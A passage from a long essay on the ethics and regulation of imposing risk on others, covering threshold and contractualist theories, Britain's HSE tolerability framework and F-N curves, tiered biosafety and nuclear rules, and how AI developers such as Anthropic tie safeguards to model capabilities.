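The first answer is convincing for a manufacturer with 60 million customers, which may never have had to justify a one-in-a-million risk to anybody. It is less convincing for someone making toast, who has no further precautions to take.

McCarthy also needed to explain why low-risk roulette is worse than ordinary activities that impose risk. He compared a pleasant Sunday drive, which gives a man living by the road a one-in-a-million chance of death, with firing a million-chamber gun at the same man for the same amount of pleasure. The risk and the benefit are the same in both cases, but most people would permit only the drive. McCarthy suggested that intentions could explain this, since the shooter means to put the man at risk and the driver only foresees it.

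Smith tests this by swapping the intentions. Suppose someone whose toaster is broken plays low-risk roulette on a neighbour because a third person has promised toast in return. The player doesn't want to endanger anyone, but the act is hardly any better. Now suppose a malicious man switches on his toaster only because it very slightly endangers his neighbour. His motive is ugly, but the neighbour could not justifiably break his fingers to stop him. Intentions may make some difference, but these examples suggest that they can't explain most of the moral difference between playing roulette on a neighbour and using a toaster.

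### Harm that needs no explanation

Smith's own solution is to redefine "high risk". If the sleeping man died, nobody would ask for a special explanation, because the bullet had to be in some chamber and it was as normal for it to be in that one as in any other. Likewise, nobody asks for a special explanation when a particular set of lottery numbers wins, even though any given set is very improbable.

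Smith proposes that people have a right against actions that could harm them without anything sufficiently abnormal happening. An outcome is abnormal, in his sense, to the extent that it needs extra explanation. If a man's toast killed his neighbour, people would ask whether the wiring was faulty, whether there was something flammable beside the toaster, and why he did not put out the fire or raise the alarm. Making toast therefore does not infringe the right. Roulette does, no matter how many revolvers there are, because a death would not need this sort of explanation.

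Smith tentatively connects this with responsibility. If faulty wiring helped to cause the fire, the man who made toast is not fully responsible for the death. The woman with the revolver would be fully responsible, because nothing else had to go wrong.

This approach can also rule out dumping the chemical in the river. If people downstream use the water in the ordinary way and swallow varying amounts, a harmful dose for any one of them would need no special explanation, so dumping the chemical would infringe a million people's rights. But if the riverbank is private land behind a high fence, anyone harmed would have had to climb over and trespass, which is abnormal, so dumping it might infringe no rights. Smith points out that the chance of someone getting hurt could be just as high as before if enough people live downstream. He accepts this result, and advises anyone who thinks the river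 is always worse than the pond to look for the reason outside the right against risk.

That is a large concession for anyone interested in how care should rise with potential for harm. Safety engineers work to make disasters abnormal. Once the chemical store has sound tanks, alarms and sprinklers, a fatal leak would require several things to fail together, and investigators would have a lot to explain, whether the store has 5 neighbours or 500. Smith also ranks outcomes by how abnormal they are but doesn't say how to work out the ranks, so an inspector could not easily use them to decide whether the store needs another alarm.

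He allows that probability can matter too. People could have rights against both kinds of danger, so that an action infringes a right if it makes harm likely or if it could cause harm without anything abnormal happening.

### Whether any line can be defended

A sceptic might conclude that the right against risk faces serious difficulties. Without a threshold, it forbids even making toast, or counts it as an infringement. A threshold would avoid this, but nobody has explained to general satisfaction why it should be set at one level of risk rather than another.

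In *Risk and Rights*, Steigleder (2012) tries to separate permissible from impermissible risks without a numerical threshold. He starts from two conflicting rights: a right not to face risks of relevant harm from others without sufficient reason, and a right, within limits, to do things that put others at risk. He decides which one prevails by considering the effects of a general rule. People need a sufficient reason to impose a certain kind of risk if allowing everyone to impose it would do too much damage to people's well-being, but they may impose it if banning it would do too much damage to people's freedom.

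Under this test, making toast is clearly permissible. Dumping chemicals in rivers is probably not, because if every firm did it, the harm would be enormous and the gain in freedom would be small. The test therefore detects a danger that looks negligible when one considers a single victim and a single act. It gives reasons to criticise a value of *t* that is much too high or too low, but it does not produce a value itself.

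A limit on risk can protect a real right even if people choose the exact number partly for convenience. A town needs one speed limit, for example, and some limits are plainly too high, even though nobody can show that driving through the town becomes wrong at 31 miles an hour rather than 30. But such a limit can't support the stronger claim that every risk just above it is wrong whatever the benefits, because nothing important changes at exactly that point.

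### What each person could refuse

T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, offers a different basis for limits. It holds that an action is right only if the agent could justify it to every individual it affects. Individuals may object on their own behalf, but their objections cannot be added together. A doctor who could either save one woman's life or cure any number of mild headaches should therefore save the woman. This seems to protect people well from being sacrificed for the convenience of the majority.

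With risk, though, the result depends on whether people judge an action before or after they know its outcome. Morgan-Knapp describes a regulator who may allow a level of pollution that exposes each of a million people to a 1-in-500,000 risk of fatal cancer, so about two of them will die. The regulator's analysis shows that this level produces the greatest expected benefit.

Suppose people judge the pollution after its outcome is known. Each victim can object that other people's benefits don't justify an early death, and no one else has an objection nearly as strong, so the regulator must forbid the pollution. But the same reasoning would forbid driving to a café, because somebody will die in a crash on such a trip, so this approach again leads to paralysis.

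Suppose instead that the people exposed judge the risk beforehand, when nobody knows who will get cancer, and that everyone has the same risk and the same share of the benefits. Each can expect to gain, so nobody has good reason to refuse. But cost-benefit analysis already gave this answer.

Fried (2012), in *Can Contractualism Save Us from Aggregation?*, argued that contractualists can't avoid the trade-offs their theory was meant to prevent. Because ordinary activities always endanger somebody, rules for them must sometimes let small benefits to many people justify a risk of serious harm to one. In her view, Scanlon conceded this when he allowed risky activities as long as people take reasonable precautions, because he thought a stricter rule would be "too confining".

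Johann Frick defends judging risks by each person's prospects beforehand. *On Ex Ante Contractualism* (Rüger 2018) sets out his main example, in which a virus will kill a million children unless they are vaccinated. One vaccine would save all the children but paralyse one leg in each. Another would give each child a 99.9% chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1% chance of dying. If a life with one paralysed leg is worth 8 on a scale of 0 to 10, each child can expect 8 from the first vaccine and 9.99 from the second. A doctor treating a single child would choose the second, and Frick sees no reason to choose differently for a million. About a thousand children will die, but the doctor can truthfully tell each family that the choice was in their child's interest. Scanlon has since moved away from judging only by outcomes, and credits Frick's work.

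Frick would reject a third vaccine that was certain to fail for a thousand children whose names the doctor already knew, because the doctor could not tell their families the same thing.

Rüger thinks Frick's view makes too much depend on knowing who will be killed. Suppose a villain has put 26 hostages in glass boxes and makes you choose where he shoots. He will either kill the hostage in the one weak box or fire at the 25 strong ones, whose occupants will survive with disfiguring injuries that reduce the value of their lives from 10 to 9.5. If you can see that Zeta is in the weak box, contractualists agree that you should save her. If the boxes are opaque, each hostage has a 1-in-26 chance of being in the weak one. Counting death as 0, each can then expect about 9.62 if the villain shoots at the weak box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others, so Frick's view requires you to let him kill whoever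 is in the weak box. Rüger can't see why making the boxes opaque should change what you ought to do.

An example that Fried takes from Sophia Reibetanz causes more trouble for scaling. A hundred labourers are working in a field that contains a mine. A passer-by can disarm it, but she will catch pneumonia if she does. If she doesn't, one labourer will certainly suffer a serious injury, which is ten times as bad as pneumonia. Each labourer has only a 1-in-100 chance of injury, so each has an objection one-tenth as strong as hers, and she may walk away. With a thousand labourers, each objection would be only a hundredth as strong. Spreading the same danger across more people weakens each person's claim to protection, as it did at the river.

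Fried thinks it is a mistake to let the strength of an objection depend on what people happen to know when they choose. She argues that every real action has an uncertain outcome, and that almost every activity is sure to kill someone if the numbers are large enough. If a vaccine has a one-in-a-million chance of killing each recipient, giving it to 10 million people means about ten deaths. Whether we describe the injections by each person's risk or by the total deaths should not affect whether they are permissible, because they are the same injections.

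### Nobody left worse off on average

Morgan-Knapp agrees with much of this but thinks Fried overlooked what contractualism can do when some people can expect to lose. Everyone in the cancer example had the same prospects, but with fracking, gas companies and their customers benefit while someone living nearby may get nothing but a risk of polluted water. That person can reasonably refuse, even before any harm occurs. A company must therefore operate so that nobody can expect to lose as a result.

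It can do this in two ways. It can build safer wells than a cost-benefit analysis would require, since its savings from cheaper construction don't benefit the neighbours. Or it can share its gains through cash payments, contributions to local services or a fund for future victims. Philosophers often discuss the Amish, who would never fly but still run a tiny risk from falling aircraft. Morgan-Knapp suggests that a tax on air travel could pay for something they want, such as better support for their schools.

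In the chemical store example, even after the most efficient precautions, each of the 5 neighbours at the smaller site had a 1-in-20 chance of death every year, and each of the 500 at the larger site had a 1-in-2,000 chance. If a death counts as a loss of £2 million, the owner would have to give each neighbour benefits worth £100,000 a year at the smaller site and £1,000 at the larger one, a total of £500,000 a year at either site. Requiring these benefits corrects the worst unfairness of the balancing approach, because the person in greater danger has a much greater claim.

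But the five neighbours would still have a 1-in-20 chance of dying every year. Morgan-Knapp's rule sets a price for imposing danger but no upper limit on the danger itself. Fried anticipated this kind of solution and thought most contractualists would resist it where lives are at stake. A poor town might refuse to accept a toxic waste dump for any sum it was likely to be offered. If the government can impose the dump anyway and send a cheque, it is choosing the site by cost-benefit analysis. Morgan-Knapp acknowledges that companies may choose poor areas, where a given payment makes more difference to people.

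The timing of compensation raises another difficulty. A company that exposes the million people to pollution could pay each of them £4 for bearing the risk, or pay £2 million for each of the two expected deaths. Both options cost £4 million and are worth the same to everyone beforehand, but most people would think it callous to give a dying victim £4. *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions* uses this "callousness objection" against the view that risks should be judged only beforehand, because that view cannot explain why victims should prefer compensation for harm to compensation for risk.

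### Fair practices of risk-taking

Hansson, who posed the problem of the repairman, later proposed a test for overriding a person's right not to be put at risk. As Morgan-Knapp quotes it from a 2013 book, the test requires the exposure to be part of a social practice of risk-taking that persistently seeks justice. The practice must work to the exposed person's advantage, and the person must accept it by using its advantages. The person must also have as much influence over the exposure as everyone in the same position could have without losing the benefits that justify it.

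Driving could pass the test, because pedestrians benefit from it too and can vote for the people who set speed limits. Roulette fails because it isn't part of any practice that benefits the sleeping man. The test therefore explains why people may impose a risk by driving that they may not impose with a revolver, which a numerical limit could not explain. Unlike Fletcher's reciprocity, it counts benefits and influence as well as the risks people impose on one another.

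The test's result depends on how broadly a practice is defined. If each chemical counted as its own practice, anyone who never used the products made with it could block its release, and industry would stop. If all of society's risks counted as one practice, a regulator deciding on gas wells in New York would have to consider air travel in California. Hansson therefore treats each whole sector, such as transport, health care or industrial production, as one practice. Morgan-Knapp replies that some people still lose from an entire sector. The Amish face danger from cars and get little from modern transport, so the test would apparently forbid modern transport.

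He also finds the reference to justice close to circular, because the test is supposed to establish when imposing a risk is just, yet it depends partly on whether a practice is meant to be just. This is a fair complaint about the test as a definition. The test is more useful as a set of questions for the owner of a dangerous site, who can answer "Do the neighbours benefit?" and "Can they influence what happens?"

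The test is better at controlling how an agent distributes risk than how much risk the agent creates. The store's owner might do well on both questions by employing local people and giving residents seats on a safety committee. The only remaining limit on the store's danger would be that it must not exceed the advantages, and the test would not require more care merely because 500 people live nearby instead of 5.

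### Risks too small to count

Some thresholds let agents ignore very small risks rather than forbidding large ones. The House of Lords applied this kind of threshold in the case of the cricket ball that hit Miss Stone. Lawyers and risk analysts call such small risks *de minimis*, from a Latin phrase meaning that the law does not concern itself with trifles.

Hansson reported that the most common proposals treat a risk of death below 1 in 100,000 or 1 in a million as too small for concern, and that proposals for a threshold above 1 in 10,000 are hard to find. He stressed that people's acceptance of these levels does not make them acceptable.

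Scientists usually can't detect a risk as small as 1 in 100,000, so a study that finds no harm is poor evidence that the risk is below that level. Hansson estimated that the risks scientists can detect are 100 to 10,000 times larger than the risks people regard as minor. If the gap is a factor of 1,000, a regulator needs a safety factor of 1,000, for example by permitting only a thousandth of the dose that showed no effect.

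Even if a risk is correctly estimated to be tiny, that may be a bad reason to ignore it when enough people face it. Hansson thought most people would give low priority to a risk that killed one person in a billion, but it would kill about eight people if everyone on Earth faced it.

Small risks from the same agent also add up. Huemer (2010), in *Lexical Priority and the Problem of Risk*, showed that any fixed limit on risk leads to a paradox if it applies to single actions. Two actions may each fall just below the limit, so that each is permissible whether or not the agent does the other, yet doing both exceeds the limit and is impermissible. His example is punishment. Suppose a judge may convict if the chance that the defendant is innocent is below 1%. If the judge convicts 100 people, each with a 0.9% chance of being innocent, there is about a 60% chance that at least one is innocent.

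A firm could evade a risk limit by dividing its operations. Suppose no tank may give a neighbour more than a 1-in-100,000 chance of death each year, and a firm owns ten tanks that each carry a 1-in-200,000 chance. Each tank complies, but together they expose the neighbour to a risk of about 1 in 20,000, five times the limit. The limit should therefore apply to all the firm's tanks combined. This also answers much of Huemer's paradox, because a tank that would be permissible alone may not be permissible when the firm has nine others. But someone has to keep a running total and decide which risks count towards it.

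Limiting a person's total risk is much harder when the risks come from different agents. If a thousand firms each give the same person a one-in-a-million chance of death, the person's total risk is about one in a thousand, although every firm can call its own share trivial. Fried notes that the information needed to add up risks over a lifetime grows very quickly, and that even a complete total would not determine which firm should stop.

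No single firm can be expected to work out that total, but each can at least add up the risk it creates itself. It could ignore a risk only if the chance of harm to each person and the expected harm to everyone exposed were both very small. Under that rule, a store with five neighbours might be able to ignore a one-in-a-million chance of killing each of them in a given year, which amounts to one expected death in 200,000 years, but a manufacturer that exposed 60 million customers to the same risk could not, because it would expect to cause 60 deaths a year.

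## Can balancing, limits and tiers be combined?

A rule that lets a firm ignore a risk only if the risk is tiny both for each person and in total already draws on two accounts. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) combined them on a much larger scale in *Reducing risks, protecting people*, its 2001 guide to its own decisions. HSE set limits on risk, required firms to weigh costs against safety below those limits, and expected good practice from everyone.

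### Three criteria and their faults

HSE started from research that sorted regulators' tests into three "pure" criteria. An equity-based criterion gives everyone a right to a certain level of protection, usually by setting a maximum level of risk, as on the threshold account. Under a utility-based criterion, regulators compare the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents, as on the proportional account. A technology-based criterion requires state-of-the-art controls whatever the circumstances.

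HSE found problems with using any one of three criteria alone. Regulators who apply an equity-based criterion often have to assume an unrealistic worst case, so they overestimate risks, alarm the public and order precautions that cost far too much. A utility-based criterion sets no upper limit on risk and doesn't account for ethical objections. A technology-based criterion would require a furniture maker to have the same equipment that keeps a medicines factory clinically clean.

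The second and third objections are convincing. The first is an objection to pessimistic estimates, and a regulator could apply a firm limit to a realistic estimate instead. A limit is flawed in a different way, because it requires nothing more of an owner who is just inside it. If the neighbours' risk were slightly below the maximum, the owner could refuse to buy a £10 valve that would halve it.

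The technology-based criterion resembles the graded account, but it requires the best equipment from everyone, whereas a graded scheme varies the required equipment with the danger.

### Three regions

HSE combined the criteria in an upside-down triangle diagram, with the greatest risks at the wide top. Risks in the top region are unacceptable whatever the benefits. Those in the middle are tolerable if the firm has reduced them as low as reasonably practicable, under the gross disproportion test. Those at the bottom are broadly acceptable, and HSE does not usually ask for more, although firms must still take any reasonably practicable precaution. Good practice applies in all three regions.

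For deaths, HSE put these figures on the boundaries:

| Boundary | Chance per year |
|---|---|
| Highest tolerable risk of death for a worker | 1 in 1,000 |
| Highest tolerable risk of death for a member of the public | 1 in 10,000 |
| Broadly acceptable risk of death for either | 1 in a million |
| Highest tolerable chance of an accident killing 50 or more people at one major industrial site | 1 in 5,000 |

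The first three figures come from HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988, revised 1992). A 1-in-1,000 risk was about the most that any large group of British workers ordinarily accepted. Only fishermen and a few small groups, such as divers and helicopter pilots, faced more. HSE thought the public's limit should be at least ten times lower, and 1 in 10,000 happened to match the average risk of dying on the roads. One in a million was roughly the risk of electrocution at home, a risk that does not make people change their behaviour.

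These facts show what people put up with, which is weak evidence of what anyone has a right to. A fisherman who accepts a dangerous job may have had no better offer. The limits are also so loose that, in HSE's words, they "rarely bite". In 1999/2000 the death rate was 1 in 21,438 for construction workers and 1 in 12,984 in farming, forestry and related work, though some jobs, such as roofing, are more dangerous than the average.

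Cost also affects where HSE sets its limits. HSE advises against new housing near a chemical plant if residents would face a risk above 1 in 100,000, which is ten times stricter than the general limit for the public. It is stricter here because refusing permission costs relatively little, while making an existing site safer can cost a great deal. HSE also adopted 1 in 100,000 as a benchmark for new nuclear power stations, partly because builders could achieve it.

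Even in the top region, HSE allows an activity to continue for "exceptional reasons", and it describes all the figures as guidelines to interpret with common sense. Outright bans are rare. One covers 2-naphthylamine, a potent carcinogen that vaporises so readily that employers can hardly control workers' exposure. HSE also justified keeping that ban on the ground that safer substitutes exist, which is partly an argument about cost.

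### What ministers accepted at Canvey Island

The figure for large accidents comes from Canvey Island in the Thames estuary, where people lived beside oil and gas installations. In 1973 United Refineries received planning permission for a refinery there. According to Hansard (1978), the official record of Parliament, an inquiry later considered whether to revoke the permission, and in 1976 two ministers asked for a study of the island's existing and proposed plants. Specialists from the UK Atomic Energy Authority did the study for HSE.

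Many islanders opposed any new refinery. In a Commons debate in Hansard (1978), their MP said Canvey's roads already carried 56,000 movements of hazardous material a year and that the proposed refineries would add 65,000.

In 1979 the government told Parliament that HSE had concluded that no plant needed to close if the owners made certain improvements, and that changes to the new projects could remove most of the extra risk (Hansard, *Canvey Island and Thurrock*). *Risques inherents aux differentes sources d'energie*, an article in the International Atomic Energy Agency's Bulletin, gives estimates that support this. It puts the risk of isolated fatal accidents from existing plants at 530 in a million a year, or 130 after improvements. With the planned plants included, the risk was 920 in a million before improvements and 140 after.

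Ministers judged the improved risk to be just tolerable, and HSE later based its limit on their judgement. But it is hard to say exactly what risk they had accepted. In the revised nuclear document, HSE put the yearly chance of a major accident causing more than 1,500 casualties at 1 in 5,000 after the improvements. An appendix to the same document gives that figure for 500 deaths, and by 2001 HSE was using it for 50 or more deaths. "Casualties" can include injured people, which may explain some of the difference between 1,500 and 500 but not the difference between 500 deaths and 50.

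The Canvey decision therefore supports a limit of roughly this kind, but not the precise figure. HSE warned that the limit might not suit other dangers, such as a burst dam or a crush in a sports stadium.

### Whether the figures still apply

HSE has not replaced the figures it published in 2001. In March 2026 the UK government said it was reviewing only how the nuclear industry applied the framework, not the framework itself. The government objected to guidance that aimed to keep the public's radiation dose from a nuclear site below 0.02 millisieverts a year, when the average person in the UK receives 2.6 millisieverts a year from all sources.

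The Nuclear Regulatory Taskforce's *Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (2025) recommended that the government, rather than individual regulators, set the national standard for tolerable risk. An expert panel was supposed to define the framework's terms for the nuclear industry by June 2026. At the end of September, Wangmo reported that the definitions were more than 90 days late.

In practice, the limit on large accidents has not been strict. HSE's withdrawn guidance for chemical sites described a policy of not forcing firms to reduce purely societal risks, where many people might die together but no individual faced a high risk. Firms were to make inexpensive improvements voluntarily. Estimates from around 2009 put about 50 of Britain's roughly 1,400 major chemical sites above the 1-in-5,000 line.

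### The limits at the chemical store

At the store with 50 neighbours, balancing allowed a 1-in-200 chance each year of an accident that would kill them all. That is 25 times HSE's limit of 1 in 5,000 for such an accident. Meeting the limit costs about £3.11 million a year instead of £1.50 million.

The limit on each person's risk is stricter still. If a neighbour would die in every accident, the yearly chance of an accident can be no higher than 1 in 10,000. Meeting this limit costs £3.45 million a year, whether the store has 5 neighbours or 500. For the owner with five neighbours, that is about ten times what balancing required. Balancing is stricter than this limit only when an accident would kill more than 2,500 people.

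A separate limit on large accidents is still useful, because an accident may not reach everybody. Suppose an accident at the store released a cloud of gas equally likely to drift in any of ten directions, with 50 people living in each. Each resident would die in only a tenth of accidents, so the individual limit would allow an accident every 1,000 years, at a cost of £2.30 million a year. But every accident would still kill 50 people, and the 1-in-5,000 limit would still cost £3.11 million.

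The owner can afford these sums because the store's precautions work so well. If the chance of an accident were 0.1 / (1 + c), the less favourable assumption used earlier, reducing it to 1 in 10,000 would cost £999 million a year, and the owner would have to move or close. A limit can therefore amount to a ban, and a firm cannot avoid it by showing that the ban would cost more than the lives are worth.

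### Plotting accidents against deaths

HSE's limit covers accidents that kill 50 or more people. To judge smaller and larger accidents, analysts draw an F-N curve. The horizontal axis shows the number of deaths, N, and the vertical axis shows F, the yearly frequency of accidents that kill N people *or more*. Each step along either axis is normally a tenfold increase.

Suppose a site has a yearly chance of 1 in 1,000 of an accident that kills 5 people, 1 in 10,000 of one that kills 50, and 1 in 100,000 of one that kills 500. At N = 5, the curve includes all three, for a total of 0.00111 a year. At N = 50, it includes only the larger two, which total 0.00011, and at N = 500 only the largest, which is 0.00001.

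A regulator can draw a limit on the same graph and require the site's curve to stay below it. In its guidance for chemical sites, HSE treated the 2001 figure as one point on a line with a slope of minus 1, so accidents with ten times as many deaths must be ten times rarer. The limit is F = 0.01 / N, which allows 1 in 500 for 5 or more deaths, 1 in 5,000 for 50 or more, and 1 in 50,000 for 500 or more. The site in the example meets the limit at all three points.

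Oddly, a site can fail this test even if it would cause fewer deaths on average than a site that passes. A second site might have only one possible accident, which would kill 50 people and has a yearly chance of 1 in 4,500. That chance is above the line, so the site fails. Yet it would cause about 0.011 deaths a year on average, compared with 0.015 for the first site, which passes.

The slope determines how much extra weight large accidents get. At the chemical store, balancing without bias towards safety allows a yearly chance of 0.25 / N, where N is the number of neighbours. The British line allows 0.01 / N, which is 25 times stricter. Meeting it exactly is therefore the same as balancing with a disproportion factor of 25, whether 5 people would die or 500. HSE reported that a study of hazardous transport used the same slope and made no adjustment for aversion to large accidents.

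A Dutch guide value for hazardous sites used a slope of minus 2. It allowed a yearly chance of 1 in 100,000 for accidents with 10 or more deaths and 1 in 10 million for those with 100 or more, so F = 0.001 / N². At the store this implies a disproportion factor of 250 × N, or 12,500 with 50 neighbours and 125,000 with 500. With 50 neighbours, the owner would have to keep spending until preventing one more death cost £25 billion. Dutch authorities could depart from the guide value if they gave reasons, and on these figures departing from it would often have been justified.

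The next table compares the yearly cost of the British requirements when every accident kills all the neighbours:

| Neighbours | Balancing with a factor of 10 | Limit on each person's risk | Limit on large accidents (slope of minus 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | £1.50 million | £3.45 million | £1.96 million |
| 50 | £2.65 million | £3.45 million | £3.11 million |
| 500 | £3.80 million | £3.45 million | £4.26 million |

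The owner has to meet the highest figure in each row. That figure comes from the individual limit at the two smaller sites and from the limit on large accidents at the largest site.

Balancing makes no difference here, but it would if precautions were cheaper. If the same protection cost a tenth as much, balancing with a factor of 10 would require the owner near 50 people to reduce the chance of an accident to 1 in 20,000, half what the individual limit allows. The main advantage of adding balancing to a limit is that an owner who has met the limit must still take any further precaution that is cheap for what it achieves.

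### Tiers in laboratories and reactors

HSE's triangle does not list the equipment that each class of danger requires. Separate rules, such as those on safety cases and licences, specify some of it.

In *The UK regulatory approach to the management of risks*, a personal account, HSE official Holmes explains that when nobody knows how likely harm is, HSE gives more weight to how bad it could be. It might assume, for example, that work with genetically modified organisms is very risky and needs strict controls. Tiers suit such cases because a regulator can rank activities by their potential for harm without knowing how likely that harm is.

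Laboratories that handle microbes use four biosafety levels, on which some AI developers have since modelled safety levels of their own. Each level keeps the precautions of the one below and adds more:

| Level | Typical microbe | Main additions |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | A harmless strain of *E. coli* | Hand-washing, no eating or drinking, work on an open bench |
| 2 | *Salmonella* | Restricted access, training on the particular microbe, ventilated safety cabinets for work that could splash or create a fine spray |
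| 3 | The bacterium that causes tuberculosis | Cabinets for all open work with the microbe, two sets of self-closing doors, air that flows inwards |
| 4 | Ebola virus | Sealed cabinets or full-body suits with their own air supply, a shower on leaving, filtered exhaust air and treated waste |

A laboratory's biosafety level depends mainly on how severe the disease is, how it spreads and whether doctors can prevent or treat it. Each level adds precautions that match how the microbe could cause harm. People catch tuberculosis by breathing it in, for example, so the precautions added at level 3 focus on air. Laboratories also assess their own work and may need stricter precautions for an unusually risky procedure, so the scheme leaves some room for balancing.

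In nuclear safety, the "graded approach" means that the strictness of controls should match the likelihood and consequences of losing control. The IAEA applies it to emergency planning. An irradiation plant might use a powerful radioactive source to sterilise medical equipment. An accident there could seriously expose people on the site but not beyond it, so the operator mainly needs plans for the site. An accident at some research reactors could expose people off the site, so the authorities also need plans to shelter or evacuate them quickly. An accident at a large power reactor could cause severe radiation injuries off the site, so the authorities must also mark out an inner zone around the reactor. In that zone they act on warning signs from the plant, if possible before any radioactive material escapes.

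A tier can also cover too much. British nuclear sites have applied nuclear procedures to ordinary hazards such as scaffolding and lifting equipment. The UK government wants this to stop where those hazards have no bearing on nuclear safety.

### The jump at a boundary

Any scheme with tiers treats some very different cases alike and some nearly identical cases differently. The IAEA sorts radioactive sources into five categories by comparing each with the amount that could severely injure someone if nobody controlled it. Category 2 runs from 10 to 1,000 times that amount, so it includes both a source at 11 times the amount and one 90 times as strong as that. But a source at 9.9 times the amount is in category 3. The IAEA's security guidance aims to minimise the likelihood of theft in category 2 but only to reduce it in category 3.

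British rules on major chemical hazards have a similar boundary. A site must write a safety report showing that it has taken all necessary measures if it holds 25 tonnes of chlorine, but not if it holds 24.

Suppose a regulator requires the chemical store to spend £3.11 million a year on precautions if it has 10 to 99 neighbours and £4.26 million if it has 100 or more. When the hundredth neighbour moves in, the owner's bill rises by £1.15 million a year and an accident becomes a tenth as likely. Balancing would have added only about £5,000 to the bill. People near a store with 99 neighbours face ten times the risk of people near a store with 100, though neither group has done anything to deserve the difference. The owner also has a motive to keep the number of neighbours below 100.

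Narrower tiers make the jumps smaller. With ten tiers for each tenfold rise in the number of neighbours, each jump would cost about £115,000 a year. But the regulator would have to write ten sets of requirements instead of one and count the neighbours much more carefully.

Limits also create jumps. Above HSE's limit for the public, a firm must reduce the risk almost regardless of cost, while just below it the firm may refuse a precaution whose cost is grossly disproportionate to its benefit. HSE partly reduces this jump by expecting the disproportion factor to rise as the risk approaches the limit. A tiered scheme could do something similar by requiring an owner near the top of one tier to consider the next tier's precautions.

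### The three accounts side by side

| | Balancing | Limits | Tiers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | Lowest total of precautions and expected harm, if the estimates are right | Potentially enormous, because cost is no excuse | Often too high at the bottom of a tier and too low at the top |
| Fairness to individuals | People with few neighbours get less protection | Nobody faces more than the maximum | Equal within a tier, but very different across a boundary |
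| Numbers exposed | Care rises with each extra person | Care rises only under a limit on large accidents | Care rises only at a boundary |
| Predictability | Poor, because people dispute the estimates | The line is clear, but a site's position may not be | Good, because an owner can look up the requirements |

The clearest advantage of tiers is predictability. A laboratory manager can find out which doors and cabinets work with tuberculosis requires without estimating the chance of an outbreak, and an inspector can check that they are installed. The owner of the chemical store has to estimate a probability to apply either balancing or a limit, and a site that appears to just meet the 1-in-10,000 limit might actually have a risk of 1 in 1,000.

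The advantage is smaller where people have little experience of a danger. Microbiologists know a good deal about how tuberculosis spreads, so they can write a sensible list of precautions. A list for a new industrial process may include expensive equipment that does nothing and omit an essential valve, so the owner still has to analyse the site.

Balancing, limits and tiers can be combined because they serve different purposes. Before anyone has a reliable estimate of the risk, tiers can set the precautions an owner must take. Limits can protect people whom balancing would neglect, and balancing can reveal cheap improvements that the other two do not require. But an owner who has to satisfy all three must follow whichever is strictest, so the combination never costs less than any one of them alone.

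The combination can be very expensive. With only two neighbours, balancing required no precautions, but the individual limit requires the owner to spend £3.45 million a year to prevent an average of 0.2 deaths, or about £17 million per death prevented. The owner would probably do better to buy the two neighbours' homes at a price they were happy to accept, which would protect them more completely than any alarm.

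## How do rules for AI tie duties to what a system can do?

Tiers are most useful where people can rank dangers without knowing how likely they are. Companies that build the most advanced AI systems, often called frontier models, can test whether a model can explain how to grow a dangerous virus, but they have no accident record to show how often someone would use the explanation to start an epidemic. Many of them have therefore adopted rules that depend on what a model can do.

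### If a model can, the developer must

Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, published the first rules of this kind, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Anthropic (2026) describes the principle as "conditional, or if-then, commitments". If a model passes a capability threshold, the company must introduce a stricter set of safeguards. It named these sets AI Safety Levels (ASLs), after laboratory biosafety levels. The policy detailed ASL-2 and ASL-3 but left ASL-4 and above largely undefined, as Anthropic hoped to define them once it knew more about models at those levels.

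Rules for AI follow the graded account, with an added difficulty. A laboratory manager knows before ordering a microbe that it causes tuberculosis, but a developer cannot be sure what a model can do until after training it. Testing is therefore one of the developer's duties.

### From a biology test to a safeguard

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, has a threshold for help with known kinds of chemical and biological weapons. A model crosses it if it could significantly help people with basic technical training, such as an undergraduate science degree, make or obtain a weapon that could do catastrophic damage, and use it.

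The quickest evidence comes from tests of biological knowledge. By February 2026 Anthropic's models passed most of these tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk from a given model was low. It could not show that the risk was high either, because someone who knows the steps may still fail in the laboratory. Anthropic supported an extensive laboratory trial, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are out before they finish.

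In October 2024 Anthropic's policy began to require a positive case that a model was still far enough from each threshold. This put the burden of proof on the developer, much as *Edwards* required the mine owner to show that more care would be grossly disproportionate. In May 2025 Anthropic switched on the ASL-3 safeguards for the relevant models as a precaution, because it could not rule out that a model had crossed a threshold.

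The main safeguard is a set of classifiers, separate programs that screen users' messages and the model's answers and block dangerous material. Vetted users can get exemptions. Anthropic also pays outsiders to find "jailbreaks", which are ways around the restrictions, and guards the model's weights, the numbers a thief would need to run a copy.

These precautions match how the harm would probably happen, as airflow controls do for tuberculosis. In May 2025 Anthropic decided that ASL-3 security need not stop sophisticated insiders. It reasoned that the danger comes from many people using an unguarded model, and that they are more likely to get access through a widely shared jailbreak than through theft by one of the few employees able to steal the model.

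### The 2026 revision

Until 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) combined tiers with a limit on training and deployment. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, quote an earlier promise not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards would keep the risk "below acceptable levels". This implied that the company would pause if it could not keep the risk that low. Version 3.0, released in February 2026, dropped the promise.

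One reason Anthropic gave was that it was unsure whether models had crossed a threshold, which made it hard to persuade other companies and governments to act. Another was that American politics had turned towards competitiveness and growth. The safeguards for higher levels might also be impossible for one company to provide. The research institute RAND describes its highest standard for protecting model weights as "currently not possible". That standard is meant to stop top-priority operations by the most capable attackers. Anthropic considered defining the higher levels so that it could easily comply, but decided that this would defeat their purpose.

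The policy now separates what Anthropic plans to do from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For biological and chemical weapons, the two columns look like this:

| Threshold | Anthropic's own plan | Its recommendation for the industry |
|---|---|---|
| Known weapons, within reach of people with basic training | Keep the ASL-3 protections or better | A strong argument that individuals and small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe |
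| New weapons, within reach of a well-funded team that lacks world-leading specialists | Apply protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, and advise policymakers on detection and response | The same argument for well-funded attackers, probably with security that could stop most state-backed thieves |

The weapons in the second row could do at least as much harm as COVID-19. The industry recommendation becomes much more demanding from one row to the next, but Anthropic's own plan changes only modestly. The minimum Anthropic promises therefore rises far less than the potential for harm.

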